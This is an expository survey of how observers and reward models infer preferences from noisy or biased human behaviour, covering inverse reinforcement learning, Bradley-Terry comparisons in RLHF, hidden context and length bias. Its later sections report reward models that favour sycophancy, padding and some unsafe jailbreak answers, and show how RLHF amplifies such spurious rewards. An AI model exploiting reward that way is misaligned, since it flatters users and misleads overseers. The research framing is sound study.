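Skalse and Abate object that squared error can be large for two reward functions that rank every policy identically, and tiny for two that rank them in opposite orders. The first and third rows show these cases. But their own distance is the same for the second and third rows, although one mistake is 85 times as bad for Hanna as the other. The last column is the relevant measure for an assistant that only has to choose her lunch.

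Small biases in her choices at the counter are therefore less dangerous than the worst-case theorems suggest. A bias reverses the sign of the inferred gap only if it is larger than the true gap, so a small bias can do this only when little is at stake. This argument doesn't help with someone addicted to cigarettes, because the bias and the harm can both be large, or with the swimmer, because the observer has to divide the value of an action between rewards at different times.

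### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options someone was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

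Hanna's menu board could cause the same problem. Suppose salad sells out on seven days out of ten, and she buys a doughnut on those days and salad on the other three. She has chosen salad every time she could, but an observer who thinks it was always available sees three salads and seven doughnuts. He infers a gap of −0.85, as he did when he overlooked the temptation.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered, using four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration among those she considered, and a robot interpreted it using the logit rule and a different set of options. They sorted the mistakes into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the person had considered the best demonstration overall, and ran 24 trials of each. They measured the loss by comparing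 the robot's result with that of a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero in every class, because the mistake usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's route.

Some cases were much worse than the averages suggest. In the worst class, the person hadn't considered the best demonstration, and the person's options and the options the robot assumed each included some that the other lacked. The largest losses there were about ten times those in the two most similar classes. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the demonstration for the worst one possible and learns the opposite of what the person wants.

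A less artificial mistake also did damage. On a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. She therefore demonstrated a long route through lava, although she would have done better to avoid the lava and never reach the goal. The robot assumed that she had considered that option and rejected it. This mistake led to a loss of 0.666 in reward, a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

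Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes do no harm on average. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration from either of two sets of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. An equal gain from one mistake then offsets any loss from the other. A robot can gain from a mistake that makes it more confident in a conclusion that happens to be right. But the theorem doesn't apply to the shopper, because she would probably have bought the cheaper peanuts if she had noticed them.

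Milli and Dragan studied a related mistake, where the observer misjudges how much a person is teaching rather than simply acting. Suppose a gardener usually cuts across a corner of the lawn but walks round it when she shows a robot the route. A robot that takes the detour for her ordinary behaviour will overestimate how much she cares about the grass. If she walks round on another day only to avoid a puddle, a robot that expects a lesson may also overestimate how much she cares.

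### How biases can help

If the observer has the right model, a biased person can be easier to understand than a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated agents. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. To represent mistaken beliefs about control, they raised every transition probability to the power n and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the only two outcomes have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, an agent with n = 2 acts as if they were 84 and 16 per cent, and an agent with n = 0.1 acts as if they were 52 and 48. Other agents were optimistic, impatient, more sensitive to losses than to gains, or concerned mainly with the best moment of an experience.

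The agents acted in 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact bias watched up to 30 actions and used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each reward function. The observer's score was the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. For every type of bias except the distorted sensitivity to gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality. The best results after 30 actions came from strong optimism, followed by the agent with n = 0.1 and the logit rule with β = 10. The researchers picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

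A bias helps an observer infer preferences when it makes people with different preferences behave differently. In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour shows whether she likes speed. Noise can help in the same way. Hanna's occasional second choices showed how she ranked soup and doughnuts.

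The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes the bias for random noise. Chan and colleagues found that such an observer could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept his prior probabilities. But an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

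## Models of risk attitude, attention, limited planning and learning, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have built behavioural models that attribute some of the noise to causes such as caution, inattention or mistaken beliefs. These models explain choices that would otherwise look careless, but each one adds something the observer has to know or estimate.

### Attitudes to risk

IRL usually assumes that people maximise their expected total reward, so that a sure €50 is as good as a coin toss for €100. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption. Their agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U applied to her total reward. If U is a straight line, she behaves as in the ordinary model. If U flattens out as the total grows, she avoids risk, and if it gets steeper, she seeks it. When nothing depends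 on chance, the shape of U doesn't affect her choices, because a higher total is always better.

In one of their examples, someone who has already collected either nothing or €1,000 can take €50 for certain or gamble on winning €150. Suppose she wins the gamble 40 per cent of the time and her utility U is the square root of her total winnings. If she has collected nothing, the certain €50 gives a utility of √50 = 7.07 and the gamble gives 0.4 × √150 = 4.90, so she takes the €50. If she has collected €1,000, the certain €50 gives √1050 = 32.40 and the gamble gives 0.4 × √1150 + 0.6 × √1000 = 32.54, so she gambles. A standard IRL method treats both occasions as the same state and has to attribute the difference to noise. Adding her winnings to the state would solve this, but the number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

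Lazzati and Metelli infer only U and take the reward, here the euros, as known. More than one U can still fit. Raising the total to the power 0.39 predicts the same two choices as taking its square root. But if the chance of winning rose to 60 per cent, only someone with the square-root utility would gamble even with an empty wallet. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utilities which fit equally well can make different predictions when either the transition probabilities or the rewards change, and that observing the person in several environments reduces the problem. They leave the harder task of learning the reward and the attitude to risk together for later work.

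### Costly attention

Matějka and McKay had derived the logit rule from the cost of information. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, looked for the same kind of cost in a very large set of YouTube comments. They grouped viewers by their commenting habits and modelled each group as a single agent. The agent decides how much attention to give a video before reacting to it, and the cost rises with the amount of attention.

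The researchers then tested whether any utility function, combined with such a cost, could make a group's behaviour optimal. They found one for most groups, and the fitted model also predicted comments accurately. Like Afriat's test for shoppers, this shows that a suitable utility function exists, but not that it describes what the viewers wanted. The method newly assumes that people choose optimally how much attention to give, so it leaves out anyone who regrets the time they spent reading comments.

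### Limited planning

People often plan in large chunks. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be quickest. Cundy and Filan represent these chunks as *options*, ready-made routines such as driving to the office. A person chooses among options and single actions by the logit rule. The observer sees only the actions, and so has to add up the probabilities of all the ways of dividing a journey into options and single actions.

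Their first test used a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. Each move carried a penalty of 1, except that entering up to five of the squares carried no penalty, perhaps because the driver liked those streets. He tended to reach a landmark by way of a familiar square beside it, so some of his routes were longer than necessary. After five journeys, a standard Bayesian method gave the true reward function a probability of less than 0.03, and more journeys lowered it further. The method that allowed for options gave it 0.55 after five journeys, although it assumed only that the driver had at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 squares.

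That driver planned exactly as the new method assumed, but Cundy and Filan's second test used real people whose goals were known. In the game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on as few links as possible. The observer sees the first few clicks and must tell the player's target from a random article that is equally far away. Adding routines for reaching popular pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", raised the average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The gain is modest, but few experiments in this field can measure how well a method infers what real people were trying to do.

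The model takes a lot of computation because the number of ways to divide a journey into routines can grow exponentially with the number of places that routines lead to. The Wikispeedia games fitted best with about 150 routines. This was far too many for Cundy and Filan to infer, so they used routines that led to the pages players had visited most often.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead limit how long a person thinks. She runs a planning algorithm for a number of steps that the observer can't see, and he infers that number together with her goal. For the woman at the cold lake, getting in is worth −9.2 and the feeling a step later is worth 10. If she looks only one step ahead, she almost never swims. An observer who assumed that she had looked further ahead would conclude that she doesn't much enjoy the feeling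 afterwards.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on routes through mazes, on what people meant in a communication task and on human chess games. It did as well as logit models or better, and the inferred budgets were related to the players' skill. But the observer has to know which planning algorithm the person is using. He also can't tell from the lake alone whether the person has a short budget or doesn't care about the feeling afterwards, so he needs to see decisions where the two would lead to different choices.

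### Mistakes that repeat

The logit rule treats mistakes as independent, so a person who takes a wrong turn today is no more likely to take it tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the rule to whole policies instead of single actions. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward). In their model, a person draws one policy and keeps to it, so her mistakes repeat and an observer can learn to predict them by watching her. When people played a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game, the model predicted their actions about as well as models trained to imitate people, and needed far less human data.

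An observer can also infer less about preferences from a record of choices when mistakes tend to repeat. Suppose the observer thinks Hanna is equally likely to prefer salad or doughnuts, knows that she chooses wrongly 30 per cent of the time, and sees her buy doughnuts ten times in a row. If her errors are independent, the odds that she prefers doughnuts are (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1. If she chose once and then kept buying the same thing out of habit, the odds are only 7 to 3. Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments didn't test this kind of inference, because the model was given the cooks' goals.

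### Known rewards and mistaken beliefs

Most methods assume that people know how likely each result of an action is. Economists call this *rational expectations*, and it lets researchers estimate the probabilities from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption, but dropping it adds many unknowns. In a problem with 20 states and 5 actions, an observer would have to estimate 1,900 probabilities to describe the agent's beliefs, as well as the agent's 100 rewards.

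The problem is easier when the reward is known. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assume that a professional tennis player wants only to win the game he is serving. On each serve he aims to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Their main data cover ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves for each. The analysis has four steps:

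1. Estimate how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is then to win the rally. Both can depend on the score and on where he aimed his last two first serves.
2. Work backwards through the scoring system to find his chance of winning the game after each choice. If he is right to vary his serves, the three directions must be equally good.
3. Calculate the serves that would give him the best chance against the same receiver.
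4. Find the beliefs that would make the serves he actually chose optimal, apart from small random shocks.

The directions were not equally good, and all ten servers could have done better. The last column of the table gives the server's chance of winning, under the inferred beliefs, if the server plans the whole game.

| Server and receiver | Actual serves | Best serves | Inferred beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
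| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 87.7% | 75.9% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 91.6% | 65.0% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8% | 93.7% | 79.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 86.9% | 58.4% |

The possible gains are so large partly because the scoring magnifies small advantages. Raising the chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 per cent raises the chance of winning the game to 62.3 per cent.

A server who planned the whole game would have to be very pessimistic for his choices to make sense. Anderson and colleagues therefore also fitted models in which the server plans only for the current point or the current serve. Planning for the point gave the best balance of fit and simplicity for four of the ten pairings, planning for the serve for three, and planning the whole game for one, while a purely descriptive model did best for the other two. With accurate beliefs, planning only for the point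 comes within one percentage point of the best possible result. They conclude that the players optimise well but have mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

The gains may be smaller than estimated. The researchers acknowledge that a receiver would adapt to a new pattern of serves. Choosing the best of several noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate how good it is. They checked for this by testing the new serves against 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, but the variations were centred on the same estimates used to choose the serves, so some exaggeration may remain. The data also leave out the speed and spin of each serve and where the receiver stood. An earlier study of nearly 500,000 serves by Gauriot, Page and Wooders found the equal success rates that theory predicts, though it looked at points rather than whole games.

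The players' estimated beliefs are less certain than their missed opportunities, because nobody asked the players what they believed. The estimated shocks are tiny, so in the model a server varies his serves only if he thinks the directions are almost equally good. The model can therefore fit his behaviour only by assigning him such beliefs.

### People who are still learning

Hanna may not yet know which lunch she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a learner who sees her own rewards and an observer who sees only her actions. One version assumes only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average regret per choice (the reward she loses by not always choosing the best option) shrinks towards zero.

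To guess such a learner's favourite option, the observer can simply name whatever she chose last. His guesses are her choices delayed by one step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss exceeds her regret by at most 1. If there are several states, he names her last choice in each, and his total loss exceeds her regret by at most the number of states.

An observer can't be sure of finding out more than a learner's favourite option. For any method of estimating rewards, there is provably some no-regret learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices. For example, a learner who soon settles on salad may behave the same way whether soup is almost as good or much worse.

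In a second version, the observer can also learn the sizes of the rewards. The learner follows the logit rule using her current estimates, which approach the truth as she gains experience. The observer works out which rewards would produce the overall share of choices each option has received so far. Suppose Hanna buys salad half the time for ten lunches, then 70 per cent of the time once she knows what she likes. After 100 lunches her overall share is 68 per cent, which gives an estimated reward gap of 0.75 if β = 1. After 1,000 lunches the estimate is 0.84, close to the true 0.85. The researchers prove that this method limits the error for every option, but the observer must know β and the sum of the rewards.

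Both versions assume that the learner eventually finds out what is good for her. Someone who tries the soup once, on a bad day, and never orders it again may not be a no-regret learner, and an observer who copies her last choice will repeat her mistake.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the observer a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by behaving imperfectly, instead of a theory of errors. He keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator exceeds her limit. The rewards in each function must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the units.

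Suppose the observer knows that Hanna's choices lose her at most 0.1 utility per lunch on average. If salad is better by g, choosing doughnuts three times in ten loses her 0.3g, so g is at most 0.33. If doughnuts are better by g, choosing salad seven times in ten loses her 0.7g, so g is at most 0.14. The observer adds a colleague with the same tastes, who buys salad nine times in ten and loses at most 0.05. With this colleague included, doughnuts can be better by at most 0.06.

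Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that it always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator's limit is less than α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of her time she spends on other pairs. If earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and she spends 30 per cent of her time on others, a limit below 0.015 guarantees a smaller set.

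Kim and colleagues also bound how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward function still in the set. The loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are low. It can also be small when nobody behaves almost optimally, provided that for every badly wrong reward function, some demonstrator's behaviour counts against it and that demonstrator's limit is nearly exact. By contrast, maximum entropy methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when the methods estimate a separate β for each person. Kim and colleagues construct data on which such a method's error stays fixed while their own bound gets arbitrarily close to zero.

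The limits are hard to find. To know that Hanna's mistakes lose her at most 0.1, someone must already know a good deal about the reward function the observer is trying to learn. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function, while a higher one is safer but rules out less. The set of possible reward functions still includes complete indifference, as in Ng and Russell's first theorem, so the method needs further rules to choose a useful reward function.

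### A separate β for each feature

People can be careless about one part of a task while they concentrate on another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at various distances. A standard method infers that the distance doesn't matter to her, so the robot carries the coffee much too close to the laptop.

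Their model gives every feature i its own βᵢ, so the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the amount of the feature along the path and θᵢ is how much she cares about it. The path reveals only the product βᵢθᵢ. If she forgot about the laptop, βᵢ is close to 0, and if she doesn't mind where the coffee goes, θᵢ is close to 0. Her demonstrations look the same in both cases.

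To find such features, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that pursue or ignore that feature. A language model estimates which features are likely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. When combining the two sets, it gives the original demonstrations less weight on the neglected feature.

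Merker and colleagues report that asking these questions recovered the reward significantly better than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about than after getting no guidance or just watching it move. The method assumes that the question doesn't change the answer, but someone who never cared about the laptop may start to avoid it because the robot's question suggests she should.

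### Better inference or only a better fit?

A more realistic model doesn't always have more parameters. Anderson and colleagues' descriptive model of tennis serves had 44, while each of their belief-based models had 33. For Nadal serving to Federer, the belief-based model in which the server plans for the point fitted almost as well as the descriptive one, with a log-likelihood of −3,570.6 against −3,569.1. This makes it unlikely that beliefs just add flexibility to the model, though a good fit can't show that they are the right explanation.

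Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same volunteer project to argue for a different explanation. Dupuy studies how much risk players take on a serve, not where they aim it, and assumes that they know their own abilities and choose perfectly. If they serve more cautiously than they should, Dupuy argues, it is because they enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with a single shot.

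Suppose a cautious serve wins 45 per cent of points, 8 per cent immediately and 37 per cent after a rally. A riskier serve wins 46 per cent, 18 per cent immediately and 28 per cent after a rally. A player who cares only about winning should choose the riskier serve. But if a rally win is worth 1.2 to him and an immediate win is worth 1, the cautious serve is worth 52.4 per 100 points and the riskier one 51.6.

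Dupuy estimates that 119 of 151 players put extra value on winning rallies, though the estimate is statistically significant for only 76 of them. Without this taste, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000. As support, Dupuy cites players who say they want to enjoy themselves on court. But a player who overestimates his risk of a double fault would also serve too cautiously, and his false belief would show up in the model as a taste for rallies.

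Anderson and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they can infer beliefs only by assuming that the players want only to win. If a player also enjoys certain kinds of point, some of the mistaken beliefs they attribute to him may really be preferences. Each study assumes what the other infers, though both could be partly right because they look at different decisions.

Showing players their own statistics would help distinguish the explanations. A server with mistaken beliefs should then change his serve, while one who enjoys rallies should keep serving the same way. A coach needs to know which kind of player he has, because advice that corrects the first player's mistake would lead the second to give up rallies he enjoys.

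## Noise models in learning from human comparisons, 2017 to 2026

People can often judge behaviour that they can't demonstrate. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore learned rewards from human comparisons. They assumed that these comparisons follow the logit rule, and companies later used the same assumption to train language models.

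### From comparison counts to rewards

Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred or that the two were equally good. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment. If r(A) is the total reward over clip A, the assumed probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

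This is the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, the logit rule for two options with β = 1. The probability is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Training adjusts the network to make the contractors' answers as probable as possible. While the robot learns to earn the predicted reward, the contractors compare clips of its latest attempts. The robot learned a backflip from about an hour of human time.

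Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question, and 70 prefer A to B. The reward gap between A and B is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If 80 out of another 100 people prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between B and C is ln(80/20) = 1.39. The gap between A and C is therefore 2.23, so the model predicts that 90 per cent of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Christiano and colleagues liken these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, which predict how often one player will beat another.

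"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) modifies the logit rule because the rule implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference in reward between two options is large. The paper assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time and follow the logit rule otherwise. If 95 people out of 100 prefer A to B, the ordinary model estimates a reward difference of ln 19 = 2.94. The modified model puts no upper limit on the difference, because about half of the random answers would favour B, which can account for all five dissenters.

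For language models, the reward model is usually itself a language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single score. A developer then trains a second language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Bradley-Terry is still the standard framework for the reward model. Its defenders needn't believe it literally; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex process and warns against reading the scores as absolute utilities.

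### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended the logit rule to almost anything a person might do to a robot. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), they treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, with probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C, and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for. Kinds of feedback differ only in their options and in what those options stand for:

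| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
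| Instruction | Everything she could have said | A random path that fits the words |

When a person switches a robot off, the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than whatever it was about to do, because she could have left it on. But a robot that is wrong about her options will also be wrong about her preferences, as in Freedman and colleagues' example of the peanut shopper. If she can't find the switch but the robot assumes she can, it will take her inaction for approval.

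Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the logit rule. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average, the logit rule is the most random pattern of choice consistent with that shortfall. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

A person may answer questions carefully and steer a robot badly, so using a single β for all her behaviour gives some of her feedback too much weight. Suppose an observer thinks Hanna's utility for salad is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than her utility for a doughnut. She says in a survey that she prefers salad, then buys a doughnut twice. If her β is 3 for surveys and ½ for purchases, the survey answer favours salad by e³, or 20 to 1, and the two purchases together favour doughnuts by e, or 2.7 to 1. The combined odds are 7.4 to 1 for salad. An observer who sets β to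 1 for both gets odds of 2.7 to 1 for doughnuts.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and switching off. They asked each simulated person for feedback about four known reward functions, five times for each, and found the β that fitted best. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward function. This worked nearly as well as using the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, it worked much better than assuming β = 1.

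Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the true reward for salad is 0.85 higher than for a doughnut, and Hanna buys a doughnut once. With an assumed β of 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 30 per cent. With β = 10, the probability is 0.02 per cent, so one mistake almost rules out the true reward function. With β = 0.1, it is 48 per cent, so the observer learns very little but isn't misled. Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β leaves the ranking intact doesn't apply here, because it assumes unlimited data of one kind.

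The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when people chose carefully, but comparisons were more informative when people chose carelessly, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A careless demonstrator can take any of a huge number of uninformative paths, whereas the robot can pick two paths that are sure to be relevant and ask her to compare them.

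Fitting β can partly make up for some systematic biases. It helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, though often much less than knowing the bias would have. It didn't help when they were too optimistic. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from these demonstrations but made no real difference to what it learned from comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, and the method requires people to act as if they wanted something the researchers chose for them.

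### Total reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up the rewards within a clip and ignores where the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a car. One ends as the car speeds towards a brick wall, before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

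They propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how much worse the behaviour in a clip is than the best possible behaviour. If nothing depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compares two clips in which every step costs 1 and the agent takes two steps. In one clip it heads for the goal, and its regret is 0. In the other it heads away, and its regret is 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Both totals are −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. With regret in place of total reward, the logit rule predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip.

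To test whether people judge behaviour by total reward or by regret, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, depending on the road. The volunteers then compared pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted new comparisons better than total reward did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The probability assigned to a person's actual answer was typically 57 per cent under the regret model and 54 per cent under the total-reward model.

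The difference mattered more for learning. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model. With enough data both models succeeded, but the total-reward model did so only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons chosen to help it. Without those, it had done worse than driving at random.

One reason is that comparing the total rewards of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step. If each step is worth +1 instead of −1, the difference between two clips' totals stays the same, but the van should now keep driving and never arrive. Regret does change, because the best behaviour changes. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand.

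The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, nothing depends on chance and both clips end the task. Two complete answers to a single question meet these conditions, but answers within a long conversation don't, because one may leave the user better placed than another for what comes next.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

Suppose ten of Hanna's colleagues each buy one lunch. Seven love salad, three love doughnuts, and nobody makes a mistake. Their combined receipts match Hanna's, so an observer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to them will infer that they came from one careless person who mildly prefers salad.

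Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. They prove that if all pairs are equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats another option. The ranking therefore depends on how often people prefer an option and ignores how strongly they prefer it.

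Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose these richer students make up 80 per cent of users and lose 1 unit of utility each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the others gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But 20 per cent of the feedback favours mentioning it, so Bradley-Terry gives that a reward 1.39 lower than not mentioning it.

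Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, however much data is available, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. The order can be recovered if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each one. Mild differences in taste might satisfy this condition, but preferences about the Pell Grant don't, because the grant matters far more to a minority. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal her utilities, if she follows the model. This doesn't work when the data don't show which user made each comparison, and each user may provide only one.

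The same failure can occur without people. *AnyRank* (2026) considers a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, and a steadier one that averages 0.85. The first wins about 70 per cent of their contests, so Bradley-Terry ranks it higher despite its lower average, and more data only increases confidence in that ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran tests on a real dataset from Anthropic, in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then checked how often each model preferred an unsafe answer when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, meaning one designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

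| Training data and method | Prefers the unsafe answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the model learned a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. This penalises answers that some people would rate highly and others very badly. The ranges also helped detect hidden context. In one version of the method, the answer itself explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

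### Length, agreement and other biases

Random errors matter much less than shared ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used the Bradley-Terry model to add noise to 300,000 comparisons, reversing about a third of them. The trend under study persisted, though it fitted the data slightly less well. But because the added errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, this test doesn't cover human errors that depart from it.

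Length can mislead a reward model just as the smell of doughnuts misled Hanna's observer. If a short answer is better than a long one by 0.4, but people judge as if the extra length were worth 1, the model learns that the long answer is better by 0.6. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) cites several studies in which measures based on people's preferences rewarded length, polished style or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

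A reward model can learn such a bias even if every judgement is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the better answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

Training then amplifies the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into true quality and a spurious part. RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), up to a constant, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a chatbot gives concise and padded answers equally often, and users accept 80 per cent of the concise ones and 60 per cent of the padded ones. If the reward model scores padded answers higher by 0.4 and λ is 0.1, the share of padded answers rises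 from 50 to 98 per cent, and overall acceptance falls from 70 to 60 per cent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual remedies, such as a penalty on length or separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but also notes that longer answers are more likely to contain what the person wanted. To set the penalty correctly, a developer has to know how much of the preference for length is a mistake, and the comparisons don't show this.

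### When no reward function fits

*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no single-number reward can fully capture cyclic preferences, such as when 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry model learns in these cases. With enough data, it finds the scores whose predictions are closest to people's real choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If all three pairs in the cycle are equally common, A, B and C get the same score. If the data contain only the first two pairs, A gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 84 per cent of people will prefer A to C, when in fact 30 per cent do. The inferred preferences therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer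 asked people to compare.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model fits if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data, the odds of preferring one answer to the other equal the ratio of their h's. This holds if the developer draws the winning and losing answers independently, for example from a good and a bad text generator. But the scores then measure how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce an answer, which may not be what anyone wants to measure.

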